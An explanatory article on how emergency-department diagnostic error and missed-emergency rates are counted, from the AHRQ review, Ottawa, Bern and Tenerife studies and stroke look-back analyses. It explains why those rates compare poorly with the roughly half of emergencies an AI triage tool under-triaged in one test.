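# How often clinicians miss emergencies, and what that means for judging AI triage

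## Missed emergencies, triage errors and the standards AI is compared with

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and where, usually before a diagnosis. Nurses do it when patients arrive at the emergency department. Staff on telephone advice lines do it from a caller's description. People also do it at home when they decide whether a pain can wait, and since 2022 they have been able to ask an AI chatbot. All of them miss some emergencies, but how many they seem to miss depends a great deal on how researchers count.

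Two widely reported figures show the difficulty. The headline of Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) summed up a study of the consumer health tool OpenAI launched that January. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where the researchers work, put the share of emergencies missed at more than half. The other figure is for hospitals. In *More than 7 million incorrect diagnoses made in US emergency rooms*, Kounang reported for CNN in December 2022 that nearly 6% of US emergency patients, or about 1 in 18, get a wrong diagnosis.

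The error rates for ChatGPT Health (52%) and hospital emergency departments (5.7%) are shares of different things, which is the main reason they don't show that the chatbot is roughly nine times as error-prone. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) collected 64 answers about emergencies. In 33 of them, the tool advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian, 2022), a review for a US government agency, estimated that 5.7% of all visits involve a diagnostic error, and most visits are not emergencies.

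Roughly the same kind of figure can be calculated from the chatbot data. The tool gave 480 answers to cases with a single correct level of urgency, and 33 of those answers (6.9%) were missed emergencies. This measure makes the chatbot look much like a hospital, but the comparison is no more meaningful than the first because the researchers chose how many emergencies to include in the test.

The two studies also counted different mistakes. The chatbot was marked wrong when it chose the wrong level of urgency, whereas the hospital figure covers wrong diagnoses, many of which were not life-threatening. Three physicians had set the correct answers to the chatbot's cases in advance, while the hospital researchers relied on records and on what they learned about patients later. The hospital's doctors could also examine patients, order tests and reassess them an hour later, whereas the chatbot got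 only one typed description of each case, with test results half the time.

### Two ways to count a missed emergency

Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department, 20 of them have an emergency, and the staff fail to recognise 5 of the 20. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the staff recognise: 15 out of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the rest, 25%. The same 5 patients are only 0.5% of visits. The arithmetic linking the two is short:

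missed emergencies per visit = share of visits that are emergencies × (1 − sensitivity) = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005

The first factor is how common emergencies are among visitors, which doesn't depend on the staff's skill. If 200 of the 1,000 visitors had emergencies, equally good staff would miss 50 of them, and the share of visits with a missed emergency would rise tenfold to 5%.

A per-visit error rate usually includes other mistakes too. If the imaginary department makes another 52 errors, such as mistaking fractures for sprains and kidney stones for a strained back, its total is 57 errors in 1,000 visits, or 5.7%, and it still misses a quarter of its emergencies. The rate would also be 5.7% if it missed none of the 20 emergencies and made 57 other errors, or missed all 20 and made 37 others. When emergencies are rare, an overall error rate is a very poor measure of how many of them the staff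 catch.

Missed emergencies can be counted as a share of all visits or as a share of emergencies, and either figure can mislead on its own. If 20 of 1,000 people have an emergency, a chatbot that tells everyone to stay at home will miss all 20, but that is only 2% of visits. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital will miss none, but it will raise 980 false alarms.

Real departments show the same gap. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, went through 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in northern California and estimated that triage nurses had rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they turned out to be. Yet the sensitivity of triage for critical illness was 66%, which leaves about a third of the critically ill unrecognised at the door. (The 3.3% includes some much milder misjudgements, so the two figures do not describe exactly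 the same patients.)

The gap between the error rate for all cases and the rate for serious cases narrows when a test includes many serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots on questions about breathing problems, and a third of the answers concerned high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of all its answers and in 8% of those about high-risk cases.

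### From first symptom to discharge

Newman-Toker and colleagues note that emergency doctors miss stroke far more often in dizzy patients than in those with weakness. A sixty-year-old woman who wakes up dizzy and is having a stroke would therefore be hard to diagnose.

Before a clinician sees them, patients usually decide for themselves whether to seek care and where, which Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) call self-triage in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. Across the studies they reviewed, laypeople recognised about 68% of emergencies, mostly in vignettes, which are short written patient cases. The result depends on which vignettes are used. In *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, laypeople recognised 67.5% of the emergencies in a traditional set and 78.6% in a set sampled to be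 more representative. If someone having an emergency blames her symptoms on a bad night's sleep and goes back to bed, no hospital records the mistake, because emergency department statistics include only people who turn up.

She might instead telephone an advice line or see a general practitioner (GP). The call handler cannot see her walk across a room. The GP can, but has few of a hospital's tests. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a scheme that splits diagnosis into seven stages: access and presentation, history, physical examination, testing, assessment, referral and follow-up. A failure at any stage can be enough to miss an emergency. The call handler may not ask the question that would have revealed her slurred speech, or the GP may suspect something serious and send a referral that nobody acts on.

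At the hospital she meets a triage nurse. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the scale that most US emergency departments use, which runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. The nurse first checks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, which means level 1. Patients who are in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress are level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will take, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous drugs. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. Abnormal vital signs can then move a patient to a more urgent level.

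None of this requires a diagnosis, but the nurse can still miss the risk. With a dizzy patient whose vital signs look normal, she would make that mistake at the second question. If she assigns the patient to level 3, the patient waits, possibly for hours, but somebody at the hospital may still notice if she gets worse.

The doctor sees the patient next and tries to work out what is wrong. Newman-Toker and colleagues say this is hard because patients arrive minutes or hours after their symptoms began, before the obvious signs have developed, and the doctor has usually never met them. Often the doctor's aim is to decide what to test, what to treat and whom to admit, rather than to reach a firm diagnosis. Doctors generally prefer an "overcall" (admitting someone who turns out not to have a dangerous disease) to an "undercall" (sending home someone who has one).

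The decision to admit or discharge a patient is separate from how urgent the patient was on arrival, and the Emergency Nurses Association warns nurses against confusing the two. A person with very low blood sugar or a severe allergic reaction belongs at level 1 but may well go home after treatment.

A wrong diagnosis, a wrong urgency level and a wrong discharge can each happen without the others. A doctor may wrongly blame the woman's inner ear but still make the right decision to admit her because she cannot stand. Urgency can also be right without a diagnosis. In an example from Kopka and colleagues, a symptom checker is right to send someone with severe chest pain and breathlessness to emergency care, even if nobody yet knows the cause. In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool correctly identified mild diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but underestimated the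 urgency and recommended outpatient care. If the nurse rightly chooses level 2 and the doctor then wrongly sends the woman home with "benign dizziness", an audit of triage would still count the visit as a success.

### Diagnostic error, harm and mistriage

Researchers have long disagreed about what a diagnostic error is. The National Academies committee reviewed several rival definitions before writing its own, now usually credited to the US National Academy of Medicine. The committee defined a diagnostic error as a failure to establish "an accurate and timely explanation" of the patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient.

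Newman-Toker and colleagues' definition of diagnostic error doesn't require a lapse in care, harm to the patient, or any chance that someone could have prevented the error. If a dizzy woman who is having a stroke goes home believing she has an ear infection, that is a diagnostic error even if no competent doctor could have spotted the stroke that night. Some earlier researchers classed such cases separately, as "no-fault" errors, and others would leave them out. One rival definition counts only missed opportunities, where someone could have acted differently and reached the right diagnosis sooner. Two teams can therefore read the same records, agree about every patient, and publish different error rates.

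"Timely" is also open to interpretation. The committee set no time limit, because some diagnoses take months and others have to be made within minutes or hours. It also accepted that a working diagnosis can be vague without being an error, which matters in emergency departments, where "dizziness, cause not yet known" may be as much as a clinician can say. Researchers therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as an error. One Swiss group compared emergency diagnoses with the final hospital ones. It excused diagnoses that were merely unspecific, but counted them as errors if they named the wrong kind of problem or left out a more important one.

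Many errors do no harm, since symptoms often clear up even when the diagnosis is wrong. Preventable harm is the narrower category of injuries that follow from a diagnostic error and that better care would have avoided. Reviewers usually judge this from the records, and the criteria can be strict. *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* relies partly on a Canadian study in which at least two of three raters trained in emergency medicine had to agree that the error had caused the harm and that the harm was preventable. They also had to rate their certainty at 5 or more on a six-point scale.

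Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. The reference standard is whatever answer the researchers treat as correct, so the meaning of both terms depends on their choice. Sax and colleagues based theirs on what happened later in the visit. They counted a level 3 patient as under-triaged if the patient went on to need one of the most critical treatments on their list, and a level 2 or 3 patient as over-triaged if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* used a physician's rating of the same child as the reference. If a nurse agreed with the physician about a child who then collapsed, the nurse's rating would be correct by the physician standard but wrong by the one Sax and colleagues used.

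### Four standards for scoring an AI's answer

Suppose the woman types her symptoms into a chatbot, and it tells her to see a doctor within two days. Whether that advice is a mistake depends on the comparator, which is the standard researchers judge it against. There are four main comparators.

One standard is the outcome, by which the advice was wrong because she had a stroke. Researchers who use this standard wait for a later diagnosis, an emergency treatment, an admission or a death, and then judge whether the original rating fitted it. They are comparing the chatbot with a perfect judge who knew at the start how things would end. Sax and colleagues use this standard when they compare assigned levels with correct ones, which assumes that someone at triage could have known exactly what care each patient would need.

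Researchers can also have a panel of experts create an answer key by judging what the right advice would have been, given only the information the chatbot had. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians do this independently, with clinical guidelines available, and for half of the vignettes the key accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels. Most of the studies that Kopka and colleagues reviewed used two or more physicians who rated the cases separately and then discussed their disagreements, but in some the researchers wrote the key themselves, and a couple relied on a single triage nurse.

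A third approach is to give practising clinicians the same cases as the AI and use their score as the human baseline. The paediatric study compared nurses with two AI models, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3, in this way. This approach still needs an outcome or an answer key to determine who was right when the nurse and the AI disagree. The paediatric study used physicians' ratings for this.

The remaining standard is what the woman would have done without the chatbot. Advice to see a doctor within two days moved her closer to the care she needed if she would otherwise have gone back to sleep, but harmed her if she would have called an ambulance. For this reason, Kopka and colleagues use laypeople's unaided accuracy as the baseline, and *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* requires that a tool's advice be accurate and also improve its users' decisions. Testing for that improvement takes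 more than an answer key. Researchers need to record what people decided after seeing the advice, and compare it with either what they had intended to do beforehand or what a similar group decided without the advice.

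## Error rates found by following patients and reviewing records

Emergency departments send most of their patients home, and the doctors seldom hear what happened next. To find out how often those doctors were wrong, some researchers phone patients a week or two later. Others review the records of everyone who came back within a few days, or compare the diagnosis a patient had when moved from the emergency department to a ward with the one in the hospital's discharge letter.

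These methods find different patients. Suppose the dizzy woman goes home with a diagnosis of inner-ear trouble, gets worse, and ends up five days later in a different hospital, where doctors find the stroke. A researcher who phones her family after two weeks will learn of the stroke, but one who reviews return visits at the first hospital won't, because she never went back there. A comparison of emergency and discharge diagnoses also leaves her out, since the first hospital never admitted her.

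Return visits are easy to review because a computer can list them. In *72 h returns* (2018), researchers at a large urban teaching hospital searched 413,167 visits and found 2,001 patients who had come back within 72 hours and needed admission. Such a list omits patients whose error came to light later, in a GP's surgery or at another hospital, and those who died at home or recovered despite a wrong diagnosis. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite research in which 37% of misdiagnosed patients went to a different hospital the next time, compared with the usual 25%.

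Comparing emergency diagnoses with ward diagnoses picks up errors that did no harm, but researchers have to assume that the ward was right. In a Swiss study of patients with vague symptoms, ward doctors corrected 9% of the emergency diagnoses and replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in another 4%. Telephone follow-up reaches people who never return to a hospital, but it takes so much work that the samples are small. It also leaves out people who have no telephone or are too ill to consent.

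### Two hospitals behind the 5.7%

Newman-Toker and colleagues reviewed 279 studies for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Most of the studies concern single diseases, and the reviewers found only two that looked systematically for diagnostic errors of every kind, one among people sent home from a hospital in Spain and one among people admitted to a hospital in Switzerland. Their estimate of the diagnostic error rate, 5.7% (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 7.1%), is a weighted average of the rates in those two studies.

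The Spanish data come from Nuñez, Hexdall and Aguirre-Jaime (2006), in *Unscheduled returns to the emergency department*. Over four months in 2004, 250 of 32,523 eligible patients at a university hospital in Tenerife came back unexpectedly within 72 hours with the same complaint. The researchers paired each of them with the next patient who had not come back, and outside reviewers compared first and final diagnoses. The two differed for 20% of the patients who returned and 4% of those who didn't. Because so few people returned, the rate for everybody is very close to the lower number:

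0.008 × 20% + 0.992 × 4% ≈ 4.1%

Scaled up to the whole hospital, that means about 50 errors among people who returned and nearly 1,300 among people who did not. An audit of return visits alone would have missed about 96% of the errors. Return visits also may not be a very good sign of a wrong diagnosis. Nuñez and colleagues found that they were most strongly associated with errors in prognosis, where the doctor had misjudged how the illness would develop.

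However, the 4% is ten patients out of 250, and the 250 had attended on the same shifts as the people who came back. Newman-Toker and colleagues point out that if one doctor had made all the errors, the study would have measured that doctor's error rate, not the department's.

*Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay* (Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues, 2019) followed 755 patients admitted to internal medicine wards from the emergency department of Bern's university hospital. Two experienced internists independently compared each patient's emergency diagnosis with the main diagnosis at discharge. The diagnoses differed for 319 patients (42%), but in most of those cases the ward had only made the diagnosis more precise or was treating an unforeseeable complication. The raters counted a real discrepancy in 93 cases (12.3%). In 68 of the 93, the emergency diagnosis didn't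 appear on the discharge list at all, as when constipation turned out to be pancreatitis.

Combining the two rates takes one more number, the share of patients whom the hospital admits. Calling that share *a*:

4.1% × (1 − *a*) + 12.3% × *a* = 5.7%

This gives *a* ≈ 0.195, but Newman-Toker and colleagues put the US share at 12.4% in the same chapter. With that weight, the average would be 5.1%, or about 6.7 million errors a year instead of 7.4 million across 130 million US visits.

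That difference is small beside the question of whom the 12.3% describes. The Bern hospital admitted 4,199 emergency patients during the study, and only 894 of them went to internal medicine. The others went elsewhere in the hospital, and the researchers did not compare their diagnoses. Hautz and colleagues warn against applying their results to emergency patients in general. They also say that they measured discrepancies and not errors, which would have required a review of how the doctors reached each diagnosis. (Their title does say "diagnostic error".)

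A more recent Swiss study suggests that the Bern figure was not due to chance. Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, found discrepancies in 10.1% of 515 patients at a non-university hospital in Fribourg. They were somewhat more lenient, accepting the emergency department's diagnosis if it explained the patient's complaint and the doctors had overlooked no warning signs, even if the discharge diagnosis differed. Their sample is a weakness because only 515 of the 3,971 patients admitted to internal medicine took part, five doctors supplied half the cases, and the researchers had no data on the people left out.

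### Ten harms and one death

The estimates of harm come mainly from Ottawa. *Adverse events among patients registered in high-acuity areas of the emergency department* (Calder, Forster and colleagues, 2010) followed 503 patients from two emergency departments there. In late 2004, a research nurse enrolled patients on randomly chosen shifts. About two weeks later, she telephoned those who had gone home. A medical student reviewed the charts of those who had been admitted. For 107 patients, they found a reason to look more closely, such as a new symptom, an unplanned return or a death. Three emergency physicians then judged each case, two of the authors reviewed the results, and an event counted only if four of the five agreed.

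Calder and colleagues identified 43 patients with adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care rather than by the disease. Ten of the 43 had a diagnostic problem, which gives the 2.0% of visits with preventable harm (10 of 503, interval 1.0% to 3.6%). Newman-Toker and colleagues mistakenly describe all 43 events as preventable, whereas Calder and colleagues counted 24. The mistake probably doesn't affect the 2.0%, because the Ottawa definition of a preventable event includes any event caused by a diagnostic problem.

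One of the ten patients died, a 55-year-old whose torn aorta was diagnosed seven hours late. The patient had chest pain that spread to the back and unequal blood pressure in the two arms, both possible signs of a torn aorta. A blood test suggested heart damage, and the emergency team referred the patient to cardiology. Another patient suffered permanent disability after doctors missed a heart attack.

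One death in 503 is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 130 million visits is roughly the widely reported figure of 250,000 deaths a year. The 95% confidence interval for that rate, based on a single death, runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or about 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year across the United States. Newman-Toker and colleagues call the interval implausibly wide and replace it with a "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4%, half to double the estimate. They defend this range with evidence from elsewhere.

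Much of the estimate for serious harm, which covers deaths and permanent, severe disabilities, also depends on the same death. The estimate of 0.3% is the average of two calculations. One started with the share of adverse events that were serious. The other started with the death rate and added about four disabilities for every ten deaths, a ratio taken from malpractice claims and incident reports.

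The Ottawa patients were also sicker than typical emergency patients. Nearly all of them had one of the three most urgent ratings on Canada's five-level triage scale, and the hospitals admitted 27% of them, about twice the US share. This hardly affects the harm rate, because diagnostic harms were about as common among people sent home (7 of 369) as among people admitted (3 of 134). It affects the death rate much more, because the one patient who died had been admitted. Adjusting the results to the US share of admissions cuts the death rate to about 0.09%, or 120,000 deaths a year, but that figure is no more reliable than the original because it still depends on one patient. The study also had biases that would lower its rates. The researchers could not enrol people who were too ill to consent, and they classed wrong treatment that followed from a wrong diagnosis as a treatment problem.

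### Objections from emergency physicians

Emergency physicians objected to the review before it came out. *AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, a joint statement published by the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, describes a November 2022 call in which professional organisations asked the agency to delay publication. They accepted that emergency diagnosis could improve, but thought the review's conclusions misleading and its tone disparaging. Freeman's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates* quotes a letter in which ten organisations feared that frightened patients would delay or go without care.

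Part of the complaint is that the data are old, foreign and drawn from very few hospitals. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, reports that residents and doctors who were not emergency specialists saw nearly 90% of the patients at the Tenerife hospital, at about three an hour. Only half the patients had blood tests and 2% had CT scans.

Newman-Toker and colleagues anticipated this and asked the researchers in all three countries how their doctors had trained. Spain had no specialist training in emergency medicine. In Bern, 26 of the 33 senior doctors had specialised in it. In Ottawa, all of them had training or certification in it, most after a five-year programme that is longer than the American one. Newman-Toker and colleagues add that studies of particular diseases show no consistent difference between US and foreign departments, and that teaching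 hospitals, where all three studies took place, may do better than others.

So the objection about foreign data applies most to the 5.7%, because about 3.3 of those 5.7 percentage points come from Tenerife, the hospital least like an American one. The objection applies much less to the harm rate, because the Ottawa doctors were at least as well trained as their US counterparts. The problem with the harm rate is that it is based on small numbers.

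Critics also say that the review judges emergency doctors on something that isn't their job. Owais Durrani, an emergency physician in Houston, told Freeman that the job is to rule out life-threatening conditions, not to find the exact diagnosis. ACEP Now similarly argued that a mismatch between two diagnoses doesn't prove an error without a full review of the case. The definition of error that Newman-Toker and colleagues used doesn't require a lapse in care, so they could count mismatches under it, but readers who hear of 7.4 million errors will probably assume they were all blunders.

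Many of the errors are surely mild. The review estimates that emergency doctors misdiagnose harmless inner-ear disorders more than 80% of the time, which adds up to over 800,000 cases a year. If that is right, these disorders account for more than a tenth of all the errors. A doctor who rules out a stroke but can't identify the inner-ear problem has done the most urgent part of the job, even if the patient would have benefited from the right treatment. This objection doesn't apply to the estimates of harm and death, which cover cases where a patient suffered because a diagnosis was wrong or late.

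The strongest disagreement is about deaths. Kristen Panthagani, a resident physician at Yale, told Freeman that the Canadian study was legitimate but far too small to show how often misdiagnosis kills. ACEP Now dismissed the "plausible range" as an invented statistic and concluded that the true rate of harm is unknown.

### How well the replies hold up

In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, the authors answered that they had not relied on one death, because several other sources of data pointed to a similar rate. The AHRQ review describes those sources, which are weaker evidence than they sound.

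One study uses records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Of about 10 million patients over 65 who went home with a diagnosis that shouldn't have been fatal, 0.12% died within a week. The authors treat this as close to their 0.2% figure. But the 0.12% includes deaths from any cause, in an age group where deaths are more common, and some of those patients would have died whatever the doctor had concluded.

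Another check uses the patients in Bern. Of those with a discrepant diagnosis, 8.6% died in hospital, compared with 3.8% of the rest. If misdiagnosis caused that whole gap, and the same applied to every US patient admitted through an emergency department, misdiagnosis would kill 0.07% of emergency patients, or about 95,000 people a year. The higher estimate of 0.19% to 0.29% depends on adding deaths among discharged patients at the rate in the Tenerife study. The Bern comparison includes eight deaths among the misdiagnosed. Hautz and colleagues say it shows an association, not a cause, because patients with complicated diseases may be both harder to diagnose and more likely to die.

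The paper also compares its estimate with autopsy research. About 3% of emergency patients die within 30 days, so if misdiagnosis kills 0.2% of emergency patients, it would account for 6.7% of those deaths. That is within the range of 5.2% to 13.1% estimated from autopsies. The check is loose, because any rate between about 0.16% and 0.39% would pass it, and the autopsy research covers hospital diagnoses in general, including those made on the wards.

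Other evidence supports a much lower number. In an analysis of almost 400,000 visits to one city emergency department over a decade, summarised in NEJM Clinician, 117 patients died within seven days of going home. About half of the deaths were unexpected and related to the visit, and 60% of those involved a possible medical error. These possible-error deaths came to 9 per 100,000 discharges, or 0.009%. Combining that rate with the extra deaths among admitted patients in Bern would give a US total of roughly 105,000 a year, less than half the headline number. This total is no more reliable than the headline number, and including deaths after the first week would raise it, so the evidence can't show whether the true number is closer to 100,000 or 250,000.

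The paper's argument that ordinary record reviews find far too little is better supported. Its pooled studies of return visits found diagnostic harm in 94 of 436,861 visits, or 0.022%. The rate in Ottawa was about 90 times higher. *72 h returns*, a single study that looked back only 72 hours, supplied about 94% of the pooled visits.

A better comparison comes from the same two Ottawa hospitals. In a later study, the same lead researcher reviewed seven-day returns and some other indirect signs of harm, and found diagnostic harm in 0.11% of 13,495 visits. Her team had found it in 2.0% when they actively followed patients. Some of the gap may come from the sicker patients in the earlier study, but an 18-fold difference is hard to explain unless the later study seriously undercounted harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues also report a 27-fold difference in deaths, but this means very little because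 it compares one death in 13,495 visits with one among 503 patients.

In a review of return visits at a small regional hospital in Denmark, 1.6% of discharged patients came back within 30 days because of a diagnostic error, a higher rate than some similar reviews have found. Nearly all of them returned within a week, so the longer follow-up period probably doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps they had no other hospital nearby, or the Danish reviewers were more willing to call something an error. Someone comparing an AI system with the human rate of diagnostic harm could take 0.022%, 1.6% or 2.0% from this literature, and would reach very different conclusions about the AI depending on which they chose.

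AHRQ issued errata and an addendum to the review by Newman-Toker and colleagues in August 2023. Ackfeld and colleagues still quoted its 5.7% figure in September 2026. They described the figure as based partly on administrative data, although it came from patients at two hospitals.

Newer US data avoid some of the old problems but measure a different rate. In *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025) studied 302,837 Medicare patients hospitalised with an emergency condition. After adjustment, they estimated that 3.2% had a potential diagnostic error, meaning that an emergency department had sent them home in the previous nine days. This is a share of people hospitalised with emergencies, so it can't replace the 5.7% figure, which is a share of all visits. It also leaves out anyone who died before reaching hospital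 and anyone whom a department admitted with the wrong diagnosis.

### When reviewers disagree

All these rates depend on doctors reading files and deciding whether somebody made a mistake. They often disagree, and the usual measure of how much is kappa, which compares the agreement between two reviewers with what they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

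A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Bern, kappa was 0.54, usually called moderate, even though the raters only had to compare pairs of diagnoses. In Fribourg, kappa between the two experts was 0.68 to 0.75. They saw only the quarter of cases that the lead investigator had found uncertain. The lead investigator classified the rest alone and could see from the discharge letters how the patients had fared.

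*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* shows why percent agreement can overstate how reliable reviewers are. Its two reviewers agreed on 299 of 347 cases (86%), but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.43. Most patients had no diagnostic error, so two people who mostly answered "no error" would agree about 76% of the time by chance.

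The error rate depends even more on how the team handled disputed cases. Both reviewers initially saw an error in 18 patients. They disagreed about 48 others, and after discussion the team classed 32 of those as errors. Most of the errors in the final count were therefore cases on which the reviewers had initially disagreed. If the team had required both reviewers to spot an error independently, the rate would have been far lower.

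Reviewers who know that a patient died may also judge the earlier decisions more harshly. Calder and colleagues could not hide the outcome from reviewers, who needed it to decide whether harm had occurred. They told reviewers to consider only what the treating doctor could have known, but accepted that hindsight might still have affected the ratings. In the Bern study, raters saw the two diagnoses but were not told whether patients had died or how long they had stayed.

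### Error rates in general practice

Newman-Toker and colleagues cite a rate of 6.3% in US primary care clinics as a sign that their 5.7% is reasonable. But much of the research outside hospitals uses a narrower definition, counting only missed opportunities to reach the right diagnosis sooner.

The best-known US estimate comes from *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014), which combined three earlier studies. One used a computer search of primary care records to find unusual patterns of return visits, another used a computer search to find signs of possible bowel cancer that nobody had followed up, and the third traced consecutive patients with lung cancer. Doctors then read the records to confirm the errors. The combined rate was 5.08%, or about 12 million US adults a year.

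Singh and colleagues thought that about half of these errors could be harmful, but they took that proportion from previous work rather than measuring it across the three studies. Their figure for everyday illness depends on return visits, so it has the weakness that the Tenerife data showed. They also had to use the two cancers to represent all other serious long-term conditions.

For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (2021), Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues randomly chose about 100 adult consultations from each of 21 English general practices, whether or not anything had gone wrong afterwards. Two GPs read each record independently and discussed any case in which either of them saw a missed diagnostic opportunity. They agreed that a missed opportunity was possible, likely or certain in 89 of 2,057 consultations (4.3%). Their agreement beyond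 chance (kappa) was 0.63, higher than in most studies of this kind.

The GP reviewers judged that 37% of those missed opportunities had led to moderate or severe avoidable harm, or about 1.6% of all consultations. That is close to the 2.0% in Ottawa, but the Ottawa researchers also counted mild harm, and their patients were acutely ill. English GP records usually include hospital letters, so the reviewers had a fair chance of learning about a later diagnosis made elsewhere. But they could judge only what the GP had written down, so a consultation would look sound if the patient mentioned a worrying symptom that the GP neither recorded nor acted on.

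Few of the people behind the American and English rates had an emergency, so neither rate reveals much about how often GPs miss one.

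## Miss rates for particular diseases, from later admissions, deaths and legal claims

To measure how often doctors miss a particular emergency, researchers can start with the people who turned out to have it. For example, they can take everyone admitted to hospital with a stroke and search earlier records for emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. They don't need to phone patients' families or judge the first doctor's notes. If a dizzy woman went home with an inner-ear diagnosis and was admitted to a different hospital with a stroke five days later, the search would find her, provided the records covered both hospitals.

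### Looking back from a stroke

Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues (2014), in *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department*, did this with 187,188 stroke admissions in nine US states. They looked for emergency visits in the 30 days before each admission and found 28,248 that had ended in discharge. At 4,439 of these, the doctor had already diagnosed a stroke or a similar problem, which left 23,809 potential misses, or 12.7% of stroke admissions. (The 12.7% still seems to include 1,339 visits at which the doctor diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, or TIA, a brief blockage that often precedes a stroke. It is hard to call those misses.)

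Many of the other visits probably had nothing to do with a stroke. About 1,000 were for bruises and other superficial injuries, and about 600 were for urinary infections. The researchers therefore picked out the patients who had gone home with a diagnosis of headache or dizziness, which strokes often cause, and called these probable misses. There were 2,243, or 1.2% of stroke admissions.

But people get headaches for other reasons too, so we need to estimate how many of these visits would have happened anyway. Dizziness accounted for 3.67% of the visits before a stroke and 1.53% of all emergency visits that ended in discharge, making it 2.4 times as common as expected. Headache was 1.9 times as common as expected. Back pain and abdominal pain, which strokes rarely cause, were less common than expected. The timing also pointed to missed strokes, with headache and dizziness visits clustered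 in the last few days before admission and back and abdominal pain visits spread evenly over the month.

The expected visits can then be subtracted from the observed ones:

(1,036 − 432) dizziness visits + (1,450 − 749) headache visits ≈ 1,305 excess visits

That is about 0.7 for every 100 stroke admissions. Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues didn't make that subtraction, and they considered even 1.2% conservative because it leaves out strokes that doctors mistook for something else, such as a stomach bug. They estimated that US emergency departments miss between 15,000 and 165,000 strokes and TIAs a year. The elevenfold difference comes entirely from which earlier diagnoses count as a miss.

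### A national look-back with 1.5 million patients

Waxman, Kanzaria and Schriger (2018), in *Unrecognized Cardiovascular Emergencies Among Medicare Patients*, used a better method to estimate how many earlier visits were coincidences. They studied 1,561,940 Medicare patients admitted to hospital between 2007 and 2014 with one of five emergencies, and counted how often emergency departments had sent them home in the 45 days before. They estimated how many of these discharges to expect by coincidence from the same patients' visits in earlier months, before the emergency could have begun. Patients who often go to the emergency department therefore raise both the expected number and the observed one.

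They calculated the miss rate like this:

miss rate = excess discharges ÷ (hospital admissions + excess discharges)

The denominator is the number of opportunities to make the diagnosis, so a patient whom one doctor sends home and another admits a week later counts twice, once as a miss and once as a diagnosis. The miss rate for stroke was 4.1%, which implies about 50,000 excess discharges over the eight years. The rates for the other four emergencies ranged from 2.3% for heart attack to 4.5% for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

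In UCLA Health's *How often are heart attack and stroke diagnoses missed*, Waxman said the results were mostly reassuring. However, none of the five miss rates fell during the study, and three rose, even though doctors were using more scans. The study excluded people in hospice care and those who had recently stayed in a nursing facility, and the patients' average age was 78. Age matters for stroke because the nine-state study found probable misses in 4.0% of stroke patients aged 18 to 44 but only 0.6% of those aged 75 or over.

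A look-back, like a review of return visits, misses patients who recovered or died without coming back. Its count is therefore closer to the number of misses that led to harm than to the number of all misses.

### Looking forward from a symptom

Researchers can also start with everyone whom emergency departments sent home with a harmless explanation for a symptom, and count how many were soon admitted to hospital with a dangerous disease. If the diagnoses were right, these patients should be admitted at the usual rate. Instead, after a diagnosis of harmless dizziness, stroke admissions jump in the first days and then level off. Heart attack admissions stay flat, which suggests that the patients weren't simply in poor health.

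The two methods together are called symptom-disease pair analysis of diagnostic error, or SPADE. They answer different questions and can give very different rates, as they do for spinal abscess, a pocket of infection that can crush the spinal cord. In research that Newman-Toker and colleagues reviewed for AHRQ, there were 1,381,614 emergency visits for supposedly harmless back pain, and 1,320 of them, about 1 in 1,047, were followed within 30 days by a hospital admission for spinal abscess. Other researchers started with 119 patients who had a spinal abscess and found that doctors had initially missed it in 66 of them, or 56%.

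A doctor who sends home a patient with back pain is therefore very unlikely to be missing an abscess. The miss rate, however, is the share of patients with an abscess who are not diagnosed promptly, and that share is high.

### Two miss rates for the same disease

The AHRQ review combines studies disease by disease. For most of the five emergencies in the Medicare study, its miss rates are much higher.

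| Disease | Medicare patients admitted | Miss rate in the Medicare look-back | Miss rate in the AHRQ review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 304,980 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Stroke | 1,181,648 | 4.1% | 17% |
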